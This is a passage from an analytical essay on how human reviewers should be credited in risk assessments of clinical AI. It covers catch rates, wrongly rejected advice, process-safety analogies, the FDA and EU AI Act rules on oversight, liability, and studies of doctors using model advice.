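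One objection to all this testing is that models change faster than anyone can run trials. Supporters can reply that a test of the whole system needn't be a full clinical trial. The London sessions took about an hour per doctor, or roughly 38 hours in total, and a developer could repeat something similar for each major version. Hospitals can also monitor the whole system in use, as the regulators' tenth principle recommends for the model.

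That reply is only partly convincing. A one-hour simulation can't show how doctors will behave after six months with a model that is nearly always right, and monitoring may detect a problem only after it has hurt patients. Someone also has to decide which updates are big enough to need a new study. The quickest way to decide is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their outputs. Even a developer committed to testing the whole system would therefore rely on output scores between studies.

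## The case for counting the reviewer only as far as measured

Under the third position, a developer reports both the inherent risk of the model's outputs and the residual risk with a reviewer in place. The developer can lower the second figure only by the reviewer's measured catch rate. A developer who hasn't tested any reviewers has to report the same figure for both.

A clinic with nobody to check the model's advice needs the risk figure for the model alone, while a hospital whose doctors resemble those in the test can use the figure measured with a reviewer. Both buyers can compare the two figures to see how much of the claimed safety depends on the reviewer.

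Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assess the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which supports this approach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) deals with much larger dangers than a wrong dose, but it would also judge oversight by its practical effectiveness "rather than by the presence of a named reviewer". By either standard, even a senior reviewer's effectiveness is unknown until it has been tested.

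### The calculation

The second figure has to include the harm that a reviewer adds as well as the harm that gets through. In words:

harm = (harmful outputs × share missed) + (sound outputs × share wrongly rejected × share of those rejections that cause harm)

In symbols, H is the number of harmful outputs, S the number of sound ones and c the catch rate. The share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects is r, and the share of those rejections that cause harm is d:

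harm = H × (1 − c) + S × r × d.

This is the earlier formula for a reviewer who can add harm, with counts instead of shares and w split into r × d. The split is useful because r is much easier to measure than d. The London sepsis simulation, for example, produced a figure for r but not d.

In an invented example, a hospital's model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. The developer assumes that reviewers catch 90% of these, which leaves 5. Someone then tests the reviewers and finds that they catch only 40%, which leaves 30. The test also shows that they reject 4% of the 950 sound outputs, or 38, and that half of those rejections cause harm. That adds 19 harmful decisions, for a total of 49. The hospital is therefore paying for 1,000 checks to get one fewer harmful decision than it would have without a reviewer.

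The developer then improves the model until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are harmful. Errors are now so rare that reviewers stop expecting them, and the catch rate falls to 20%, so they miss 8 of the 10. If they still reject 4% of the sound outputs, they add about 20 harmful decisions, which brings the total to about 28, compared with 10 without a reviewer.

| Invented case | Harm with no reviewer | Missed by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Harm with the reviewer |
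|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed catch rate of 90% | 50 | 5 | not counted | 5 |
| Measured catch rate of 40% | 50 | 30 | not counted | 30 |
| The same, counting wrong rejections | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Better model, catch rate of 20% | 10 | 8 | about 20 | about 28 |

Patients are still better off than with the old model, since harm has fallen from 49 to 28. But the reviewer, who made almost no difference before, now nearly triples the harm.

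The last row is based on the questionable assumption that reviewers who have relaxed enough to miss 80% of errors still reject as much good advice as before. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A person who needs less evidence catches more errors but also rejects more good advice. Relaxed reviewers would therefore probably reject less good advice. If they rejected only 0.4% of it, they would add about 2 harmful decisions and the total would be 10, the same as with no reviewer.

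Because of this trade-off, a catch rate is almost meaningless without the rate of wrong rejections. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. An assessor needs to measure both rates in the same test, with the same reviewers.

The possibility that a reviewer might add harm also weakens the third position's default, which is to give an untested reviewer no credit. That default assumes the reviewer has no effect, so it can understate the risk. In the last row of the table, an assessor who used it would report 10 harmful decisions when the true number was 28.

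The formula can also undervalue reviewers because it covers one output at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting a single output from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and has the system retrained or its use restricted. A radiologist who reports a recurring mistake might prevent hundreds of later ones. That benefit would show up as a lower H after the next update, not in the radiologist's catch rate.

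### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A hospital whose reviewer catches a measured 40% of harmful outputs might add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 60% and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of harmful outputs. Of the original model's 50 harmful outputs, 18 would get through instead of 30.

Independence here means that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. If the two have the same blind spots, they can miss exactly the same 60%, and the second reviewer catches nothing new. In general,

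share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

If the second reviewer misses 80% of the harmful outputs that got past the first, 48% of all harmful outputs get through. Two people with complementary knowledge could let through fewer than 36%, but a hospital would have to test them together to find out.

Even two independent reviewers can make things worse if either can reject an output. If each wrongly rejects 4% of sound outputs, again independently, together they reject almost 8%. If half of those rejections cause harm, they add about 37 harmful decisions to the 18 the reviewers miss. The total of 55 is higher than with one reviewer or none.

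In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a British fuel terminal, and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of specialists from industry and the regulator, then wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which includes advice on operators who check each other's work. If the first operator points out the wrong valve, the checker may correctly confirm that it is closed without noticing the mistake. A checker who relies on the same faulty information will probably repeat the first operator's mistake. The first operator may also take less care, trusting the checker to find any errors.

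The group therefore wants assessors to explain why a checker would catch an error that the first person missed. It describes four levels of dependence, from "complete", where there is no such reason, to "low", where the checker is independent enough and the check is designed to reveal the error. Assessors who can't justify their explanation should give the check no credit.

The barcode scan in the San Francisco overdose would have failed this test. A doctor's review would also fail it if the doctor checked a model's treatment advice only against the model's own summary of the patient's record. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor has no way to notice that the advice ignores it.

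### Medical devices: instructions come last

Crediting people only on evidence is well established in other safety work. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, ranks the measures a manufacturer can take. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, manufacturers should first try to design a hazard out, for example by making it impossible to touch live parts. If they can't, they should add protective measures such as covers or alarms. Information for users, including warnings, instructions and training, comes last. Manufacturers must verify that each measure works and doesn't introduce new risks, such as wrong rejections.

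For a model that recommends doses, software that blocks any dose above a fixed limit would rank above an instruction telling doctors to check every dose. The instruction would probably count as information for users, which is the lowest-ranked kind of safeguard, so a manufacturer who relied on it alone would have skipped the higher-ranked ones.

Europe once seemed to give such instructions no credit. An annex in BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), which compared the standard with the EU directives of the time, told manufacturers not to attribute "any additional risk reduction" to information given to users. Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information* argues that this lumped together information about a risk and instructions for avoiding it. Telling a technician to unplug an electrical device before opening it makes a shock less likely if the technician complies, whereas just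 telling people that the device could shock them does not. On this reading, manufacturers can claim credit for an instruction if they prove that it works, usually through usability tests. This comes very close to the third position.

Newer guidance helps AI developers less than they might hope. In June, ISO (2026) published a technical specification on applying the standard to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the specification lists overtrust in its table of hazards, but complains that it covers what manufacturers should worry about and "rarely how much or how to measure". A manufacturer could therefore write "overtrust" in a risk file, name the clinician as the safeguard and still not know how often the clinician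 catches the model's errors.

### Process plants: a limit on credit

Chemical plants use a method called *layer of protection analysis*, which can include a human operator as one of the safeguards. It multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems. A reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the rising pressure could cause a fire. An operator who hears an alarm should shut off the steam, and the analysts assume a 0.1 probability that this fails. A relief valve fails with probability 0.01, and three other safeguards each fail with probability 0.1. Multiplying these numbers gives one fire in ten million years.

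A failure probability of 0.1 means a catch rate of 90%, which the developer assumed in the worked example. In a chemical plant, that is about the most a company can claim without meeting much stricter requirements. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the British safety regulator, HSE, allows an alarm and its operator to reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety system under IEC 61511. Elsewhere, HSE gives 1 failure in 10 as typical for a well-designed system and says 1 in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring. For a person under stress, the draft in Frederickson's paper puts the probability of failure at 0.5 to 1.

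In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept the 90% on expert judgement alone only if the response doesn't require several people and the operator has at least 15 minutes, explicit criteria and instructions, and feedback that the action is working. Otherwise, the company has to calculate a figure or collect its own data. Bridges and colleagues consider data from the site itself the most robust evidence, ahead of generic figures and predictions, and want companies to run drills to get it.

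A doctor reviewing a model's free-text advice would often fail this screening. The doctor may have no explicit criteria for rejecting the advice and may never learn whether a rejection was right. A doctor on a busy ward is also unlikely to have 15 minutes to review each output.

The credit also depends on what went wrong. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through the overfilling of a fuel tank. If someone has chosen the wrong tank, the operator who responds to the high-level alarm gets the usual 0.1. If the tank's gauge has failed, the operator gets no credit, because the alarm relies on the same gauge. A second operator with a separate way to measure the level gets 0.1 in both cases. Bridges and colleagues also give operators no credit for correcting their own mistakes, since whatever caused the mistake may still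 be present.

By the same reasoning, a doctor would have different catch rates for different errors by one model. A doctor who knows the patient's weight may well notice a miscalculated dose. If the weight in the record is wrong and both the model and the doctor rely on it, the doctor deserves no credit. A doctor who typed the wrong weight into the model is an even weaker safeguard.

Equipment also limits how much credit a reviewer can be given. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives example calculations in which the hardware of an ordinary control system contributes a failure probability of 0.045, so even an operator who never made a mistake would respond successfully only about 95% of the time. This is another reason for a hospital to test reviewers on the screens they use.

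Process safety's principle is more useful to AI assessors than its figure of 0.1. A plant operator usually has one correct response to a rare alarm, whereas a doctor might review dozens of outputs in a day, most of them sound. The multiplication also counts only failures to act, not the harm from acting wrongly. Using 0.1 for a doctor would repeat the developer's mistake of assuming a 90% catch rate.

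### Nuclear plants: error rates from tables

Nuclear engineers also needed to estimate how often operators make mistakes, including operators who check other people's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave them a standard reference for this, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. To make an estimate, an assessor breaks a job into steps, chooses an error probability for each and adjusts it for conditions such as poor labelling or inexperienced staff. The Process Safety Leadership Group refers readers to the handbook for help with dependence between people and safeguards.

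Probabilities from a handbook are weaker evidence than the third position requires, because nobody has measured the particular checker. Nuclear analysts have good reason to use them, since serious accidents are too rare to provide much data, but a hospital whose doctors review thousands of outputs a month could measure its own error rates. There is also little reason to think that error rates for checking valves would apply to checking a model's prose.

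Estimates can also vary with the person making them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, developed a newer method partly to reduce the differences between analysts' estimates. A developer who chooses the analyst might therefore get a more favorable figure without changing anything about the reviewers.

### A catch rate can go out of date

A measured catch rate describes the people, model version and conditions that were tested, and any of these can change soon afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. An assessor who had measured only the first months would have been wrong about the following years. The book also warns that approving every decision individually turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many, so a hospital's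 catch rate could fall just because it got busier.

Process safety has had the same problem. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, drew on years of reviewing companies' risk studies, including those that fuel depots submitted after the Buncefield explosion. Companies made optimistic claims about their operators and used data that didn't fit their own situation. Chambers also questioned how anyone could show that operators remain as reliable as first estimated.

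One remedy is to report each catch rate with an expiry date, the model version, the kind of reviewer and the workload. Bridges and colleagues want companies to retest human safeguards periodically and audit the results, typically after one year and then every five. Five years is far too long for a model that changes every few months, but each extra test takes doctors away from patients.

This objection is serious, but it applies even more strongly to an assumed catch rate, which has no date or place at all.

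### False precision

A single figure for residual risk can look far more certain than it is. In the invented example, reviewers caught 20 of 50 harmful outputs, or 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%. The number of missed outputs could therefore be between 23 and 36, and adding the 19 harmful rejections brings the total to between 42 and 55. The figure without a reviewer, 50, falls inside that range, so the test can't show whether the reviewer helps. The range also assumes that the estimate that half of wrong rejections cause harm is correct.

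Better models produce fewer harmful outputs, which makes it harder to measure how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 2 of only 10 harmful outputs, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 6% to 51%. Collecting enough natural errors to narrow that range could take a very long time, which is one reason to use seeded errors, planted on purpose, instead.

An average also hides the difference between absurd errors and plausible ones. Reporting a range for each kind would be less misleading, but harder for a buyer to use when comparing two products.

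Chambers also warned that focusing on numerical estimates of human reliability can distract engineers from finding barriers against human error. Before Buncefield, depots relied on operators both to control the filling of a tank and to notice when it went wrong. Afterwards they kept the operators but added an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer of protection. A hospital that has measured a catch rate of 40% for overdoses would probably protect more patients by having the software block the largest doses than by spending another year finding out whether the rate is really 45%.

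## How law and liability count the reviewer

Some laws already treat human review as a safeguard, usually without anyone measuring what the reviewer catches. In the United States, software can fall outside medical device law if a clinician can check its recommendations. The European Union requires providers of high-risk AI to make human oversight possible, but sets no performance standard for it. Other rules determine who is responsible for the harm when a reviewer misses something.

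### The American exemption

US law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress made an exception for some clinical decision support. The current official interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions it interprets are in the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

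1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is also to let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it.

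One FDA example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It meets the first two conditions because it works from ordinary medical information. The third is harder to meet because the FDA expects software to offer options instead of a single directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The developer could then sell the program without FDA review. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would oversee it as a device.

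The FDA's tolerance for software that offers a single recommendation is new. Under the 2022 guidance, as Price describes it, software had to offer more than one, because people would tend to defer to a single recommendation. The National Law Review notes that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

Under American law, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on who reads its advice, as well as on the advice itself. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers counts as a device, while software that gives the same advice to a doctor may not.

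To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. This information lets a doctor check a recommendation but doesn't ensure that the doctor will. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and it doesn't ask for a catch rate.

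This exemption therefore gives an untested doctor more credit than a chemical plant's operator gets. The doctor's presence can help remove a product from device regulation, while the operator is normally credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The comparison is a little unfair, because Congress was deciding what the FDA should regulate, not estimating how often patients would be harmed. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring software back under device law after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

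Price objects that the exemption relies on a professional with the time, training and inclination to review recommendations. A hurried doctor might take the first item on a ranked list. Price was writing about the older guidance, and the objection applies even more to software that offers only one recommendation.

Language models add a further difficulty because their answers can be hard to check. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter article (Ashoo, 2026), divides the task into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient. The first step is easy, but the third can take about as much work as answering the question without AI. The model's explanation may also be plausible without accurately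 describing how it reached the answer, so a doctor could review the stated reasons for a recommendation carefully and still not know the real ones.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information, so it doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition.

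For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may avoid device regulation, but one that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours is still a device. A sepsis model that recommends hourly doses of noradrenaline would almost certainly be a device too.

This rule treats working conditions as part of the risk, as supporters of judging the whole system would want. The FDA's guidance cites only one source on the effect of urgency, a 2004 conference paper, so the evidence for the rule is thin. The rule also depends on the software's intended use, and a doctor can be rushed even when the decision isn't urgent. In the FDA's examples of acceptable software, developers expect the professional to have enough time and training to understand the supporting guidelines or studies. A clinic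 that gives its doctors a few minutes per patient could use the same software without changing its legal status.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for selecting job applicants. The Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text) requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

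The provider must supply the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Both people could still make the same mistake, for example if they look at the same blurred image.

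Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. They don't think a paragraph in the manual is enough to comply, but they see a considerable risk that providers will read the rule that way.

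The duty also falls partly on the wrong organisation. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but it can't stop a hospital from giving one doctor too many outputs to review. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That rule doesn't mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly have a duty to raise awareness of it too.

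Article 14 has no equivalent warning about rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers may therefore encourage overseers to correct too much, leaving deployers and the people affected to bear the consequences. In the earlier formula, the article pushes the catch rate up but does not address wrong rejections. Legislators may have accepted this tradeoff because they preferred some human error to a shift of power to machines.

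### Does anyone have to prove that oversight works?

Article 14 doesn't require a provider to test its overseers or report what they catch. Elsewhere, the Act requires technical documentation showing that a system meets all the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. An authority could therefore ask a provider for evidence that oversight is effective, but Article 14 doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

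Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" sets the legal standard. On their reading, a provider that never assesses whether its awareness measures work has not met its obligation. This interpretation is sensible and would bring the law close to the third position. No court can apply it yet because the duties haven't taken effect.

A violation would be hard to prove after an accident. If a doctor approves a wrong dose, automation bias is only one possible explanation, since the doctor might have chosen the same dose unaided. A single decision rarely shows which explanation is right, and re-enacting the case as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions that overseers received or check time stamps for signs of inattention, such as an approval two seconds after a long recommendation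 appeared.

The court may also have no agreed correct answer to compare the decision with. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider set as its minimum for fairness. The employer might still consider the process fair, and the provider's threshold wouldn't bind EU discrimination law. It would therefore be unclear whether an overseer who let the result stand had made a mistake.

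Some providers could struggle to collect the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems that companies build on another firm's language model. The company selling the recruitment system is responsible for compliance but may lack technical information that only the model's developer has. Employers may then find it harder to oversee the system properly.

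The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices, it postponed them until August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for compliance were late. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so providers may eventually get better guidance on what effective oversight involves.

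The amendment left Article 14 as it was, but it weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will also be exempt until their design changes significantly.

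Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expects most AI medical devices, including decision-support software, to count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them. Software that recommends treatments and avoids device regulation in the United States could still have to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Those requirements could change for medical devices before they apply. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection.

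### Who answers for the harm

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that occurs. The policy treats AI like any other tool for diagnosis or treatment, whose conclusions the professional must check. Ashoo notes that it requires this while accepting that doctors may be unable to explain precisely how a complex system reached its recommendation.

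According to JD Supra, the policy isn't binding, but it matters because the boards behind it have authority over doctors who use AI. Courts still decide malpractice claims, and they might find a hospital or developer at fault as well as the doctor.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to worry about such policies. Elish studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, and argues that people can wrongly blame someone who had little control over the system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an ethnography organisation, describes a "moral crumple zone" as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

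The nurse in the San Francisco overdose designed neither the scanner that confirmed the wrong dose nor the system whose alerts doctors had learned to ignore, yet would be easy to blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues similarly complain that responsibility is moving from developers to doctors. Neither argument excuses every reviewer, since a doctor who had time to read a recommendation but approved it unread did have control.

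Ben Green objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, so the rules legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility while the algorithm's faults remain.

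Green's subject is government, where people often can't refuse to let an algorithm affect them, so the argument may apply less strongly to a doctor choosing whether to consult software. The argument also depends on evidence that reviewers perform poorly, and their performance could differ between tasks. Green's remedy would still suit medicine well. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

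### The case for a responsible clinician

There are good reasons to keep a particular clinician responsible. A doctor who must answer for a decision has a motive to examine it, and the patient has someone to question. The doctor may also know things about the patient that aren't in the record. The American College of Physicians is broadly on this side, recommending that AI complement clinicians' decision-making rather than supplant it (ACP, 2024).

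Patients may care about more than accuracy. Price suggests that they may want a doctor who puts their own outcome ahead of the system's overall performance, or feel that a decision by a machine harms their dignity. A catch rate wouldn't measure either concern. Price also notes that doctors have their own reasons to stay in charge, including job security and prestige.

This argument is persuasive when the clinician has enough time and authority to disagree with the software. Otherwise, holding the clinician responsible still gives the patient someone to complain to, but probably doesn't protect the patient much.

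### Responsibility and probability

Both sides of this debate can confuse who is responsible for a harm with how likely it is. In the earlier invented example, a model produced 50 harmful outputs and the doctors reviewing them missed 30. A law could make either the doctors or the developer liable for those 30, which would decide whom the patients could sue, but 30 would still get through until somebody changed the model or the way people reviewed its outputs.

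People can be held responsible for harms they couldn't have prevented. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's careless accident even if nobody at the office could have stopped it. A society could also hold doctors responsible for AI errors that they rarely catch, perhaps to give patients a clear way to get compensation. Whether that would be fair to doctors is a separate question from how many errors they catch.

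A developer who writes in a risk file that "the physician is responsible for the final decision" may be correct about the law, but that statement is no reason to lower the estimate of how many harmful doses reach patients.

Liability can change the probability of harm by changing what people do. Laux and Ruschemeier include accountability for outcomes among the factors psychologists link to automation bias. Doctors who fear a lawsuit might check more carefully and miss 20 harmful outputs instead of 30, but they might also reject more good advice. A developer who faces less liability might put less effort into fixing the model. To find out whether a liability rule had made patients safer, a hospital would have to measure how many harmful outputs the model produced, how many the doctors caught, and how often they rejected good advice, both before and after the rule took effect.

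## Does including the reviewer change the verdict?

The choice of what to judge matters only if the answers differ. In two medical studies they did, and adding a reviewer sometimes made the result worse. An American group scored AI systems on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, then scored generalist doctors on the same questions with and without AI. In Kenya, researchers studied an alert system by tracking the model's advice, the clinicians' responses and the patients' recovery.

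### Advice scored as if a doctor followed it exactly

In an electronic consultation, a doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. *First, do NOHARM* describes a benchmark of 100 cases that researchers adapted from real electronic consultations at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties. Specialists also picked ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as an extra item of medical history, which produced 1,000 variants.

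In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue, and her doctor asked whether she could. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended continuing with a slower infusion and extra drugs to dampen the reaction, and it scored lower than GPT-5.5.

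To score such answers, the researchers built a list of 4,249 actions a doctor might take, merged from 17,278 good and bad suggestions by eight language models. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action that rating. A language model then compares each answer with the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80, against 0.78).

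The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system therefore did better than inaction, which is relevant where patients wait months for a specialist. But inaction is a weak baseline, because a doctor whose question goes unanswered will usually still do something.

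The percentages assume "direct application" of the advice, the researchers' term for a doctor doing everything the model recommends and nothing else. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so most of the result depends on the assumption that the doctor adds nothing. If a model makes 100 severe errors, 80 of them omissions, and its user would have thought of half the missing actions anyway, 60 errors remain even if the user follows every bad recommendation.

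The researchers partly concede this. Their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. They suggest that a clinician who would "blindly follow" the model's plan as if it were complete may be more responsible for some of these errors than the model is. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might not treat as part of the question. The researchers also say their rates measure performance on these cases, not how often real patients would be harmed.

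Omissions are still a concern because a plan that lacks an urgent test can look as complete as one that includes it, and a doctor who has to ask a specialist may not know which test is missing. The only way to find out how much a real reader adds to a model's advice, and how much the reader takes away, is to give the advice to doctors.

### What doctors did with the advice

The same researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States and gave each six cases from the benchmark. For two cases, the physicians could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works. For another two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything they liked, including AI. The researchers graded the resulting 606 written plans in the same way as the models' answers. A plan gains points for actions the patient needs and loses points for bad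 ones, and a severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one.

Physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but their plans still scored lower than those many AI systems wrote alone. The chat transcripts show that one reason is that physicians often left out appropriate actions GPT-5.4 had suggested. The physicians also thought of good actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

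On this evidence, including the reviewer makes the verdict on the strongest models less favourable. The physicians discarded part of what made the model's output good, so the result after their review was worse than the output alone. An assessor who asked instead whether physicians are safer with the model than without it would reach a favourable verdict from the same trial.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians. They sent the chatbot a message in only 222 of the 404 cases where the rules allowed it, and averaged 1.8 messages when they did. The low scores come partly from cases where the physician didn't ask for advice. A physician may also tell a patient when to come back but not write it down for a study, although the instructions asked for complete plans.

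The score is also a poor guide to rare disasters. It adds up small and large errors, so a physician could lose points for skipping routine counselling and still stop a fatal prescription. The high-scoring combined plans were also hypothetical. They were longer than either source, and no doctor had to carry them out or explain them to a patient.

### An alert system in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's alert system, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record each time the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge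 before continuing, but the officer can then leave the decision unchanged.

The officer is therefore reviewing criticism of a decision he or she has just made, which is harder than judging someone else's proposal, especially if the patient has already heard the plan. Penda's first design sent alerts when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, and officers found it awkward to take back what they had said.

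In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who didn't. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in the background with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check still rated at least one section red. At first the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda then sped up the software, coached the clinicians and told them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

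A clinician can clear a red alert by following bad advice, so a low rate of uncleared alerts doesn't prove that care improved. To check whether it did, the researchers asked 108 physicians to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one treatment error fewer for every 14 visits. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

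GPT-4o was the underlying model throughout, so the improvement is good evidence for judging the whole system. But Penda also adjusted the model's instructions during the first month, so some of the improvement may have come from better alerts rather than more attentive clinicians.

The absence of a red alert was weak evidence of safety. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. These rates depend on a demanding standard that the physicians applied inconsistently. When two of them rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29).

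OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Hiding which clinicians had the tool protects the ratings from some bias, but an independent test was still needed.

Two deaths during the study show that a correct output doesn't always help the patient. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who didn't have the tool. AI Consult, running in shadow mode, raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who did have the tool, and the model recommended oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning.

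### Safe advice and unsafe advice in a trial

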